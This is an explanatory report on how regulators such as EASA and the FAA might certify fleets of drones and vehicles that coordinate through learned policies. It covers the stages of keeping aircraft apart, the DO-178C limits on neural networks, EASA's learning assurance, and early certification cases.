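# Certifying learned coordination in drone and vehicle fleets for civilian airspace

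## What has to be certified when a fleet learns to coordinate

In learned coordination, several vehicles share space or tasks by following learned policies. A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network, that engineers train instead of writing by hand. The idea applies to delivery drones, air taxis and driverless road vehicles, which all have to pass close to one another without a person steering each one. In civilian airspace, such a fleet needs certification, which is a regulator's finding, based on evidence, that a product, an operator or a service meets the safety rules. The main regulators here are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

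Aviation regulators developed their rules for machines whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. An airliner's software comes with a written description of what it should do in each circumstance, and an inspector can check the software against that description. Training a fleet produces no such description, so the regulator has to decide whether to approve the network, the process that trained it, the aircraft with safeguards around the network, the traffic service that connects the aircraft, or the company that flies them.

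### Three stages of keeping aircraft apart

Aviation separates aircraft in three successive stages, each with less time to act than the one before.

In strategic deconfliction, planners remove overlaps between flight plans before take-off. Airliners in the United States follow schedules that sequence them at fixed points along the route, while drones can reserve volumes of airspace through a digital traffic service. These plans work only if aircraft keep to them. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, argue that when air taxis fly point to point in heavy traffic and changeable conditions, their schedules may become invalid too often to be sufficient on their own.

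The middle stage, tactical separation, happens in flight. A controller or a computer compares predicted paths and changes an aircraft's speed, heading or height while a small correction is still enough. At this stage, drones that fly beyond the visual line of sight (BVLOS) of the person responsible for them need some form of detect and avoid, which is the ability to sense other aircraft and manoeuvre clear of them.

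Collision avoidance is the last layer, acting seconds before a potential impact. Large aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) or its successor, ACAS X, which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Aziz and Wei keep this layer beneath their learned one, so TCAS or ACAS X takes over if speed changes fail to resolve a conflict.

A learned policy could be used at any of the three stages. At the planning stage, it would most naturally run in a central service. The FAA has begun to buy AI for that stage. DroneXL's *FAA Awards SMART Air Traffic Contract to Air Space Intelligence* (2026) reported a 12-year, $875 million award for air traffic AI, but a supply contract does not show that the system is safe. Tactical separation could run in a central service or aboard each vehicle. A central service has data on all the traffic, but one fault or outage there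 affects every aircraft at once. A policy aboard each vehicle keeps working when the radio link drops, though with information only about its nearest neighbours.

Collision avoidance has to run on board, and neural networks have already come close to being used for it in real avionics. According to *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022), engineers modelled ACAS X as a Markov decision process (a mathematical description of choices whose results depend partly on chance), and the ACAS Xu variant compresses the resulting policy into a set of deep networks. This is a borderline case of learning, because the networks only imitate a policy that was calculated. Engineers can therefore check the networks against the original policy, which they can't do for a policy trained from scratch.

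### How a fleet learns

A fleet can coordinate without learning to. CORDIS's *Helping drone swarms navigate the skies safely* (2021) describes LABYRINTH, an EU-funded project meant to let one operator run up to ten drones from a single ground station. Its software followed rules that people had written and could defend. It calculated smooth paths with a planning algorithm, assigned flights to different altitudes, and resolved any remaining conflicts by checking distances and slowing the lower-priority drone.

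A common alternative is multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The multi-agent version puts many learners into the same simulated airspace. For each aircraft, the others are part of the environment. In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a study of urban air taxis, other aircraft affect a learner only by changing its situation and its reward. Nobody programs a right of way, so if aircraft learn to yield to one another at a junction, it is because yielding earned higher rewards in training.

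Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a worked example in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, which simulates two rival delivery companies over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas, with ten drones each on four fixed routes that merge in two places and then cross. Every three seconds, each drone's network received the drone's speed, heading and distance to the next waypoint, and the distance, speed and heading of nearby drones ahead of it. It then commanded the drone to slow down, hold speed or speed up. Coming within 100 metres of another drone incurred a penalty of 1 and removed both from the simulation. Between 100 and 500 metres, the penalty shrank with distance from a maximum of 0.1. Reaching the destination brought a reward of 0.1, and delays and speed changes incurred tiny penalties. Each company's drones shared one policy, which the company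 trained without showing it to the other. Training took 2,500 simulated runs, a little over seven hours on one graphics card.

In simulations where one company's drones were faster and could see farther than the other's, two fleets following hand-written rules averaged 0.77 near-collisions per run, while two learned fleets averaged 0.22. A learned fleet paired with a rule-following one averaged the fewest, at 0.006. Some of the improvement may come from caution, since drones in the all-learned pairing took about a quarter longer to arrive than those in the all-rules pairing. The simulations used only one map and gave the drones perfect knowledge of their neighbours' positions.

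### How certification normally works

To certify an airliner's systems, engineers first list the ways each function can fail and rank each failure by its effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The rates in the table come from the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one accepted way to meet the rule for large transport airplanes. The last column adds the matching level in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

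| Class of failure | Typical effect | Tolerable average rate per flight hour | DO-178C level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
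| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

A single failure, however improbable, must also never lead to a catastrophe. Under the circular, multiple failures count as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent of one another.

Small drones have different rules and targets, but the same reasoning and the same problem apply. Nobody can fly a billion hours to check that a system meets its target, and the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because no one can determine all the states the system could be in. The alternative is development assurance, which is evidence that the team worked in a way that catches mistakes. The more harm a failure would do, the more rigour is required, and this degree of rigour is called the assurance level.

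Certification relies mostly on two documents. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems, and calls for evidence that the requirements are right and that the design meets them. DO-178C covers the software. Suppose a drone must stay 100 metres clear of others. A high-level software requirement might be to slow down whenever the predicted distance falls below that figure within the next 30 seconds. Low-level requirements then specify how the software computes the prediction and how hard the drone brakes. Programmers write code for each of them, and testers write tests. The developer must be able to trace every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Finally, the developer measures structural coverage, the share of statements and branches in the code that the tests have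 exercised. Code that no requirements-based test reaches suggests that either a requirement is missing or the program contains something nobody asked for.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) checks whether a neural network can meet each of the DO-178C objectives. Its findings apply well to the Dallas drones.

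A developer can still write a top-level requirement such as "stay 100 metres clear" in plain words and test the finished system against it, but no low-level requirement spells out when to brake. In the Dallas simulation, the 100-metre rule entered training as a penalty ten times the size of the reward for a delivery. That ratio sets only a preference for keeping clear, and the trained network may or may not keep to it in situations that seldom came up in training.

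The next problem is traceability. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map those numbers to particular functions. An inspector cannot point to the weights that handle merging traffic. For the same reason, a human reviewer cannot judge a table of weights for accuracy or consistency.

Code coverage also fails as a check because it is too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network is a short sequence of multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly picked input exercised all of it. A developer can therefore reach 100 percent coverage and learn almost nothing from it. Filing the weights as configuration data, which DO-178C allows for items such as lookup tables, does not help either, because the developer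 would then have to verify all the behaviour that the data produce.

The DO-178C objectives that a neural network cannot meet are those on low-level requirements, and the standard drops them at Level D, the level for minor failures. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network trained beforehand and then frozen can satisfy all the remaining objectives. This is of limited help with separation, where a failure may mean a collision with an occupied aircraft. It could help where another, conventionally assured system is responsible for safety, as in the simplex architecture, where a monitor takes control away from the untrusted component.

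Two other common objections seem weaker. The first is that learning systems can change their behaviour in operation, which, as Baheri and colleagues point out, contradicts the certification guidance. That applies to a system that keeps learning in service, but a developer can freeze the weights before the first flight. The second is that networks can give different outputs for the same input. This objection is also limited, because a frozen network that always issues its highest-rated command will give the same output for the same input on the same hardware. The lasting difficulty is that nobody can predict that output by reading the network.

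If an applicant skipped the chain and simply measured how often the fleet fails, the rate would probably be far above one in a billion, judging by the Dallas figures. Twenty flights of seven to nine minutes add up to under three flight hours, so the two learned fleets had roughly one near-collision every 12 flight hours, and the best pairing had one every 400 or so. The comparison with one in a billion is unfair because passing within 100 metres is not a collision, the routes deliberately forced drones into bottlenecks, and the other two stages of separation were missing. Even so, those two stages would have to reduce the rate by a factor of millions.

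### What a fleet adds

A fleet adds further problems to those of a single aircraft with a neural network aboard. The first is that evidence about a policy applies only when it flies alongside the policies it was tested with. Sharifi and colleagues' results show this when near-collisions within a company are separated from those between companies. Compared with the all-rules pairing on the same routes, learning cut near-collisions between drones of the same company by about nine tenths, but between drones of different companies by only two fifths. Near-collisions between companies made up about three quarters of those that remained. Drones that shared a policy had in effect learned to coordinate with copies of themselves. Sharifi and colleagues also trained each pairing afresh, so their figures don't show what happens when a policy meets a partner that was absent from its training, as it would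 in a real city every time a competitor updated its software.

A new route layout can have a similar effect. Aziz and Wei warn that policies of this kind often overfit, working in the airspace they trained in but failing in another. They trained theirs on two routes crossing at varied angles, then tested it on new layouts. Their best version kept near-collisions close to zero throughout, but on randomly drawn routes aircraft spent about 50 times as long inside one another's protected zones as on a simple merge, even with fewer aircraft in the sector. Aziz and Wei attribute this largely to their aircraft being able to change only speed. The number of aircraft also matters. An older network design used for comparison went from 0.008 near-collisions per run with up to five aircraft to 0.337 with eleven or more.

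Nobody can test every combination of situations because there are too many, even in fleets smaller than the 20 drones in the Dallas simulation. Suppose a drone describes each neighbour by five variables (distance, bearing, difference in height, heading and speed), each divided into 20 values. One neighbour can then appear in 20⁵ ways, or 3.2 million, and a simulator that checks a million situations a second finishes in a little over three seconds. A second neighbour raises the total to 20¹⁰, about 10 trillion, which takes nearly four months to check. With a third neighbour, the simulator needs about a million years.

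The count overstates the problem in some ways, because many of the situations are harmless, swapping two identical neighbours changes nothing, and no sensible tester would check every cell in a grid. But it also leaves out how a conflict unfolds over time, since each cell is a single instant, and the possibility that a network may respond differently to two points inside the same cell. Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Computing on the Fly*, a report from a workshop of 47 drone and computing experts, make the same point about exponential growth and add that coordination which works in simulation may produce oscillations or deadlocks among real vehicles. They list as an open research problem collective behaviour that a regulator could certify.

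Certification also has to address common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several vehicles fail together. An airliner's designers can guard against a broken part by fitting a second one, but a second copy of software contains the same mistakes as the first. The FAA accordingly lists errors in requirements, design and implementation among the sources of common-cause failure. Vehicles that share one policy also share its flaws. If a flaw makes a drone speed up into a merge, the drone arriving from the other side may speed up too, just when the two need to behave differently. Mixing policies would make the flaws more independent, but whether it worsens coordination seems to depend on the mix. In the Dallas simulation, two separately trained fleets had most of their remaining near-collisions with each other, yet a learned fleet paired with a rule-following one had the fewest near-collisions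 of all. The circular offers little guidance on how to choose, because it analyzes each airplane individually.

### What regulators have approved so far

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced an approval for learned coordination of several vehicles in civil airspace. This is weak evidence that no such approval exists, because an approval may describe an operation without describing its software, and companies treat their control policies as trade secrets.

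The developments reported in the news are narrower or earlier in the process. *FAA Approves Long-Range Drone Flight to Offshore Oil Platform* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA cleared one operator, Skyways, to fly beyond visual line of sight on one route, between Louisiana and a Shell platform in the Gulf of Mexico. A month earlier, the agency was still paying for research into detect-and-avoid systems and traffic-management tools, according to *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research* (Ryan, 2026). In September, EASA was still moving toward AI requirements for particular domains, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The standards that an applicant would cite are also unfinished. *WG-114*, the page of the AI working group at the European standards body EUROCAE, lists the group's machine-learning standard as a draft due at the end of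 2026, and a separate analysis of what that standard lacks for reinforcement learning as due in June 2027.

Drone light shows and delivery fleets need not involve learned coordination. A light show may put hundreds of aircraft into tight formation, but each usually follows a path that software worked out before take-off, so the aircraft have no need to respond to one another. Delivery fleets are harder to classify from outside. A company can keep many drones apart with non-overlapping flight plans and fixed priority rules, so a large fleet in service does not show that a regulator has accepted a learned coordinator. An outsider also cannot rule out learned components, for instance in the cameras that pick out a landing spot. Those components raise the questions about traceability but not the ones about fleets.

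Regulators and engineers have proposed six approaches to certification. EASA and the standards bodies would assure the learning process by asking for evidence that the data, training and testing produced a model that works across its declared conditions. The FAA has leaned toward judging the finished function under its existing rules, regardless of the technique used to build it. Control engineers would leave the learned policy unproven but limit it at run time, using a monitor that hands control to a trusted fallback before harm occurs. Under the frameworks for drone traffic management, the authority certifies the service that passes plans and warnings between vehicles. Road regulators have approved driverless-car operators on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The sixth approach keeps a human in charge of the fleet, with the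 power and responsibility to intervene.

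## Assure how the policy was learned: EASA and the standards bodies

A trained system's behaviour comes from its data and training, which an inspector can examine even if they cannot read the policy from its weights. EASA therefore wants the developer's evidence to cover the data and training, alongside the usual evidence about code and hardware.

In a paper that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, EASA proposed shifting assurance toward the correctness, completeness and representativeness of the data, and toward the learning itself. EASA considered the main challenge to be guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on operational data that was not in its training set. It calls the resulting evidence learning assurance.

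Roughly, data are correct if the labels are right, complete if they cover all the conditions the developer has declared, and representative if common situations are as common in the data as they will be in service. Recordings of drones merging on calm days could be correct but incomplete, because they leave out gusts.

EASA's reasoning has changed little since. In September, EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, and that nobody can separate that behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

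EASA replaces the missing link between requirement and code with the operational design domain (ODD), the declared set of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft guidance, explains that EASA treats the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. Inspectors can at least check whether an output came from conditions the developer declared and tested, even though they cannot trace it to a specific rule.

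### One component's path through the W

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design running down the left side and verification running up the right. EASA adds a second V to make a W. The first V covers the data and the model, and the second covers the software and hardware that run the model in the aircraft.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that went through this process at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. A helicopter has no sensor for its own weight, so the usual figure is a conservative estimate that adds up the airframe, crew, fuel and payload. A neural network that estimated weight from how the helicopter takes off could improve terrain warnings and help engineers decide when to retire parts.

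The first stage is writing the requirements. Valot and colleagues assumed that the safety assessment would place the estimator at Level C, the level for major failures. They had no formula linking speed or engine power to weight, so they could not specify the right output for each input and wrote statistical requirements instead. The average error had to stay below 3 percent of the maximum take-off weight, which is 150 kilograms for a helicopter with a five-tonne limit. The model also had to account for more than 80 percent of the variation in weight.

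The network receives 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. Each estimate thus uses 350 numbers covering about 12 seconds of flight. The ODD sets a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, and the engineers can narrow these limits where data are scarce or the model performs badly. A separate function marks the estimate as invalid whenever the inputs fall outside the ODD.

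Data management follows. The records came from Airbus helicopters in service, and the test data had to be records that the network had not seen in training. The software also rescales every parameter to run from 0 to 1:

x′ = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

With a speed range of 0 to 90 metres per second and an altitude range of 0 to 6,000 metres, a speed of 45 and an altitude of 3,000 both become 0.5. Without this scaling, the network would give altitude more weight simply because its numbers are larger.

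Training then produces a recurrent network, which reads a sequence of measurements in order, here both forward and backward. Model verification checks whether its performance on the test data will hold for other flights. Valot and colleagues required a probability of at least 99 percent that the average error across the whole ODD would lie within 5 percent of the figure measured in the test, which raises the limit from 3 to 3.15 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 1,500 independent take-offs are enough, a number aircraft makers can collect.

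The second V of the W starts from the trained network, which replaces the low-level requirements that nobody can write for it. Programmers have to reproduce every multiplication in the network. Valot and colleagues changed its internal functions to avoid slow exponentials and to keep every intermediate number within a fixed range. They generated the code with a modelling tool and stored the weights in a separate data file so that retraining would not change the code.

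On the target hardware, the deployed network had to match the trained network's output bit for bit and finish in under a millisecond. The smallest change in the inputs that the computer can represent had to change the rescaled output by less than a thousandth. The team tested the software on two processors with different compilers and found that older avionics computers could run it.

The two independent checks are the separation of test data from training data and the regulator's own audits. EASA's proposed rules would require independence between data sets, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The regulator normally conducts four audits during a software project.

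The second V of the W gives much stronger evidence than the first. In the second V, engineers can establish almost beyond doubt that the aircraft runs the network they trained, whereas in the first they establish how well that network performs on average. An average error below 3 percent is compatible with an occasional error of 30 percent, which the requirements on rounding and number ranges would not catch. Such an error may be acceptable in a weight estimate at Level C, but separation between aircraft depends on performance in rare cases, which average error does not measure.

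### Where a coordinating fleet falls on EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority a person hands over to them. The descriptions in this table follow mefby's account of the 2026 draft, and the fleet examples are illustrative.

| Level | Who does what | A fleet example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system analyses information, with no user and no link to a decision | Compiling traffic statistics |
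| 1A | The system sharpens what a person perceives | Highlighting two drones on converging paths |
| 1B | The system helps a person choose an action | Suggesting which drone should slow down |
| 2A | The system acts to help a person reach a goal, and the person can override it at any moment | Adjusting speeds while an operator watches |
| 2B | Person and system share a goal and a picture of the situation | Replanning routes together around a closed area |
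| 3A | The system has full authority, and a remote person steps in when alerted | Drones settling merges themselves, with a supervisor on call |
| 3B | The system has full authority, and no person takes part | The same drones with nobody on duty |

A central service that only advises a controller would be at Level 1, and so would a cockpit display. Learned coordination aboard the vehicles is harder to keep below Level 3. Each drone in the Dallas simulation chose a speed command every three seconds, so an operator responsible for ten of them would have 200 commands a minute to follow. The operator could in principle override any of them, which is the condition for Level 2, but would probably act only on an alert, as at Level 3A. EASA told the Asian and Pacific authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so a nominal override button may not satisfy the agency.

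EASA uses an assurance level, separate from this level, to account for how much harm a failure could do. The scale depends on where the policy runs. According to mefby, a policy aboard a drone would receive a development assurance level, and one in a traffic service would receive a software assurance level. A fleet that splits its coordination between drones and a traffic service would have to satisfy both.

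### The rules so far

EASA has worked through concept papers, which are published guidance, toward formal regulation. The formal project is rulemaking task RMT.0742.

| Document | Date | Coverage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2, machine learning other than reinforcement learning | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment | 10 November 2025 | Levels 1 and 2, supervised and unsupervised learning | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
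| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second proposal under RMT.0742 | Planned for 2026 | Application to each aviation domain | Still to come in September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard | Due at the end of 2026 | Excludes unsupervised learning; reinforcement learning handled separately | Draft |

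In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, such as the helicopter's weight at each take-off. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for patterns in data without being given answers. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is neither. A fleet that learns this way and decides for itself is outside NPA 2025-07 because of both its learning technique and its level of authority. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that EASA intends to extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, gives the work a narrower starting point by basing it on Issue 02.

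A developer could get around the limit on technique by training a network to imitate an existing policy, as in ACAS Xu. Imitation is supervised learning, with a right answer for every input, even if the original policy came from reinforcement learning. The imitating network would fit the process well, but someone would still have to show that the original policy was safe, and the limit on authority would remain.

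None of these documents is binding on drone makers in general. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that the paper was not "definitive or detailed guidance", and NPA 2025-07 is still a proposal. In September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on it. But EASA can make parts of the guidance binding on a single applicant through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for one product that the general rules don't cover. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) says the agency was already using its concept papers this way. For now, a developer has to meet the existing aviation rules and any requirements EASA adds for its project.

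The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, amends the EU's basic aviation law through its Article 108. When EU authorities write aviation rules on AI, they must now take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. A drone maker would meet those requirements mainly through EASA's rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to them.

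EASA told Halldale that its proposal would also initially cap how critical an AI system's function may be, and would bar systems from learning in operation. Developers would have to train offline and release each new version through a documented change process. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. These dates are second-hand forecasts, and an applicant with good evidence could win approval sooner.

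The industry standard should fill in much of the practical detail. EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it together, so it has two numbers. It defines the documents that a machine-learning project should produce and connects them to DO-178C, though the connection is still unclear in places. Valot and colleagues could not tell how the requirements of the first V should relate to DO-178C's high-level requirements, and decided to treat the two as the same.

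The standard's exclusion of unsupervised learning has already affected the weight estimator. Its designers wanted a second safeguard, a model that detects combinations of inputs unlike any in the training data. Such a model learns from unlabeled data, so NPA 2025-07 covers it but the standard does not. Reinforcement learning has to wait for EUROCAE's separate analysis.

### Extending the method to reinforcement learning

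Proposed Issue 03 is EASA's first guidance to cover reinforcement learning. According to mefby, the first V now covers managing "scenarios" as well as data, and the developer has to show that they are correct, complete and representative. The change makes sense because in reinforcement learning the system creates its own data as it trains. The take-off records existed before anyone trained the weight estimator, and the network could not alter them. But if a drone learning in a simulator starts to slow down early, it has fewer close encounters and learns less about how to escape from one.

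The evidence about the data therefore has to cover how the data is generated, starting with the simulator. The Dallas drones had perfect knowledge of their neighbours. A developer would have to simulate realistic position errors, delays and lost messages instead, or show that they make no difference. The developer would also have to show that the scenarios are representative. Four routes on one map can't represent a city, and a complete set would also have to vary the layout, the amount of traffic and the behaviour of other companies' drones.

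The reward has no counterpart in supervised learning. A reviewer can easily check that a penalty, such as the one for close encounters in the Dallas simulation, is coded correctly. It is much harder to show that the highest-scoring behaviour is also safe, because the reward for many quick deliveries may outweigh the penalty for a rare collision.

When two companies fly learned policies in the same airspace and one retrains its fleet, the other's test data become less representative even though its own network has not changed. EASA's ban on learning in operation stops a policy from drifting, but it does not stop the traffic around it from changing. A company could limit its ODD to traffic running the policy versions it had tested against. Every update by a competitor would then take the company's drones outside their declared conditions until it had tested again.

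EASA is considering uses where this would matter. Waller's agency slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list detect and avoid among the uses of AI, along with conflict management in U-space, the European Union's legal framework for digital drone traffic services. But EASA's (2026) announcement of the June draft doesn't mention fleets or agents that learn together.

A collision rate is also harder to measure than the average error in the helicopter case. Measuring that error to within 5 percent took about 1,500 take-offs. Measuring a collision rate with the same precision and confidence takes about 2,650 collisions, and a fleet fit for approval should have almost none. A developer can make a looser claim, such as that the rate is below some limit, or rely on simulation, where collisions do no harm. Relying on simulation again raises the question of whether the simulator is accurate.

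Proposed Issue 03 would also reward systems that improve safety. Certification has traditionally been based on the consequences of a system's failure, with no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under "net safety benefit", as mefby describes it, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could drop one assurance level, for instance from B to C. A dedicated EASA board would decide whether to grant this credit. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and no system could fall below a set minimum level.

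The credit would probably be of limited use for learned separation, even though the drop in near-collisions in the Dallas simulation makes it look like a natural candidate. If a failure could bring down an occupied aircraft, the exclusion for catastrophic failures is likely to apply. If a failure could only destroy two small drones over empty ground, the required level may already be close to the minimum. The credit could matter most between these cases, for example over a town, where falling drones could injure a few people.

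An applicant would also need evidence of the benefit. The draft allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside real traffic to gather data. This suits a camera that looks for other aircraft, because engineers can check its reports against the aircraft that were there. It suits coordination less well. If a shadow policy only recommends that a drone slow down and the drone carries on, the drone behind never has to react, so the developer learns the policy's first action but not how the rest of the traffic would have responded.

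### The test case: a camera that spots other aircraft

Among publicly known products, a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean has come closest to completing this process. It uses an onboard camera and a neural network to detect gliders, birds and other hazards that may carry no transponder, and it alerts the pilot. AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean was seeking approval from EASA and the FAA together for two versions, PilotEye for airplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, both at Level C.

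Daedalean's method follows the first V closely. Its chief executive at the time, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri that the company trains the network on one data set, verifies it on a separate one, and then locks it. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, adds that performance falls as visibility worsens, which is the kind of limit an ODD has to include. In the same article, Gouverneur said that no practical test of the regulators' new concepts had begun before this project.

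The certification has taken longer than planned. In June 2025, when two of the four audits were complete, AIN expected it by the end of that year. AOPA later reported that the third audit had been due to start in the summer, and that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that approvals might come within 12 months, first for a system that warns of runway overruns and then for one that detects traffic.

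Neither agency appears to have announced a certificate for the detector by early December 2026. One may have been issued without being reported, since an approval for a single piece of equipment can attract little attention. The delay may also have commercial causes. ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026) reports that the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs in January 2026. Destinus said that civil work would continue, but it put Gouverneur in charge of military programs and listed swarming among its intended uses for the technology.

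Even if the detector were certified, that would only modestly support the case for certifying learned coordination. The detector works on one aircraft, learns from images that people can label, and leaves every decision to the pilot, and its mistakes do not change how other aircraft behave. If EASA and an experienced developer need several years to certify it, a fleet trained by reinforcement learning will probably take longer, even once the missing guidance is available.

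### Whether a sound process yields sound behaviour

A team can follow every step of learning assurance and still produce a bad policy. It can declare a sensible ODD, choose its data carefully, keep the test set separate, and end up with a network that does something dangerous between two test points. Conventional software has a similar weakness, since DO-178C also relies heavily on process, but it has two supports that learning assurance lacks. An inspector can trace each line of conventional code to a purpose, and the industry has decades of service experience that connect the process with safe results.

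EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. Its aim, in mefby's summary, is "bounded and managed uncertainty". Bounding means limiting where the system may operate and how much depends on it, and managing means watching its performance in service and correcting it when it deteriorates. For example, when the weight estimator's inputs leave the ODD, the software marks the estimate as invalid, and the crew still have the cautious sum they use today.

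This is a good answer for components like the estimator, but even there the boundary is imperfect. The ODD sets a range for each of 14 parameters, and a take-off can stay inside every range while combining values in a way absent from the training data. The second safeguard was meant for such cases, but it belongs to a type of learning that the industry standard excludes.

Declaring an output invalid outside the operational design domain (ODD) is a weaker safeguard for a fleet. A drone approaching a merge still has to do something, and its neighbours are relying on what it does. Whatever pushes one drone outside its ODD, such as a sudden storm, may push out all the others at the same time. The uncertainty is bounded only if there is a safe action that every drone can take at once, and learning assurance does not provide one.

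Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA has set out what developers must achieve with concepts such as the ODD, but has issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for doing so. EASA has funded research on the problem, including the MLEAP project on how well models generalise. Until there are agreed methods, each applicant has to negotiate with the agency over how much evidence is enough, and two applicants may get different answers.

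The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a more basic objection. It told Halldale that systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that humans must remain the only decision-makers. Under that standard, better data and training records would not make a neural network that separates aircraft on its own authority acceptable. EASA is less strict about what people need to understand. It asks for one kind of explanation for users during operation and a more technical kind for engineers and accident investigators. At Level 3B there is no user to receive the first kind, so the technical explanation would have to be sufficient on its own.

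Service experience could eventually settle part of this dispute, but it can accumulate only once a certified product is flying. If components with strong learning assurance fail less often than those with weak assurance, regulators will have a reason to accept the process for more critical functions.

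## Judge the function under existing rules: the FAA

The FAA begins with what a system does aboard the aircraft and how much harm its failure would cause. Its rules require an applicant to show that equipment performs its intended function and that the risk from any failure is acceptable. They apply whether engineers build the function from relays, code or a trained network. The FAA sets out this position mainly in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024. It used the same rules when software first entered aircraft designs, and it expects them to be adequate for trained networks. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi maker Joby Aviation told an industry panel that "machine learning is just one way to implement a function," as *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reported.

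The rules are separate from the guidance on how to satisfy them, and the FAA accepts that the guidance falls short. Traceability is missing, and engineers may also be unable to list the ways a network could fail, which the standard failure analysis requires. An applicant therefore knows how safe the function must be but has no accepted way to show it. The FAA wants to develop the missing methods on real projects, starting with those where a mistake would do the least harm.

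### The roadmap's principles

The first of the roadmap's seven principles is to work within the existing aviation system. Another limits the FAA to safety and leaves wider ethical questions to others. Bias still counts where it affects safety. For example, the designer of a pilot-health monitor would have to show that it works for pilots of every ethnicity.

The FAA also tells developers to avoid personification. A network can perform autopilot functions, but it cannot be a copilot, because it cannot be accountable. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility passes to the designer. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) extends the principle to words such as "teaming" and "assistant", although EASA calls its own Level 2 "human–AI teaming". The framework also requires one system integrator to take responsibility for the whole aircraft system, including ground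 stations and outside services. A company that flies its own drones can fill that role. When two rival fleets meet at a junction, there are two integrators, and neither is responsible for how the two policies combine.

Under the incremental approach, the FAA and a company work out the evidence for one project and record it in an issue paper, which sets out a novel certification problem and the agreed way to resolve it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer for the 2025 European Rotorcraft Forum, describes an early example from Collins Aerospace. A small neural network replaces a slower calculation for recommending a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. They then agreed on a method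 of compliance at Level D, the level for minor failures. Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel that the work with the FAA took over a year and that the goal was to test the certification path.

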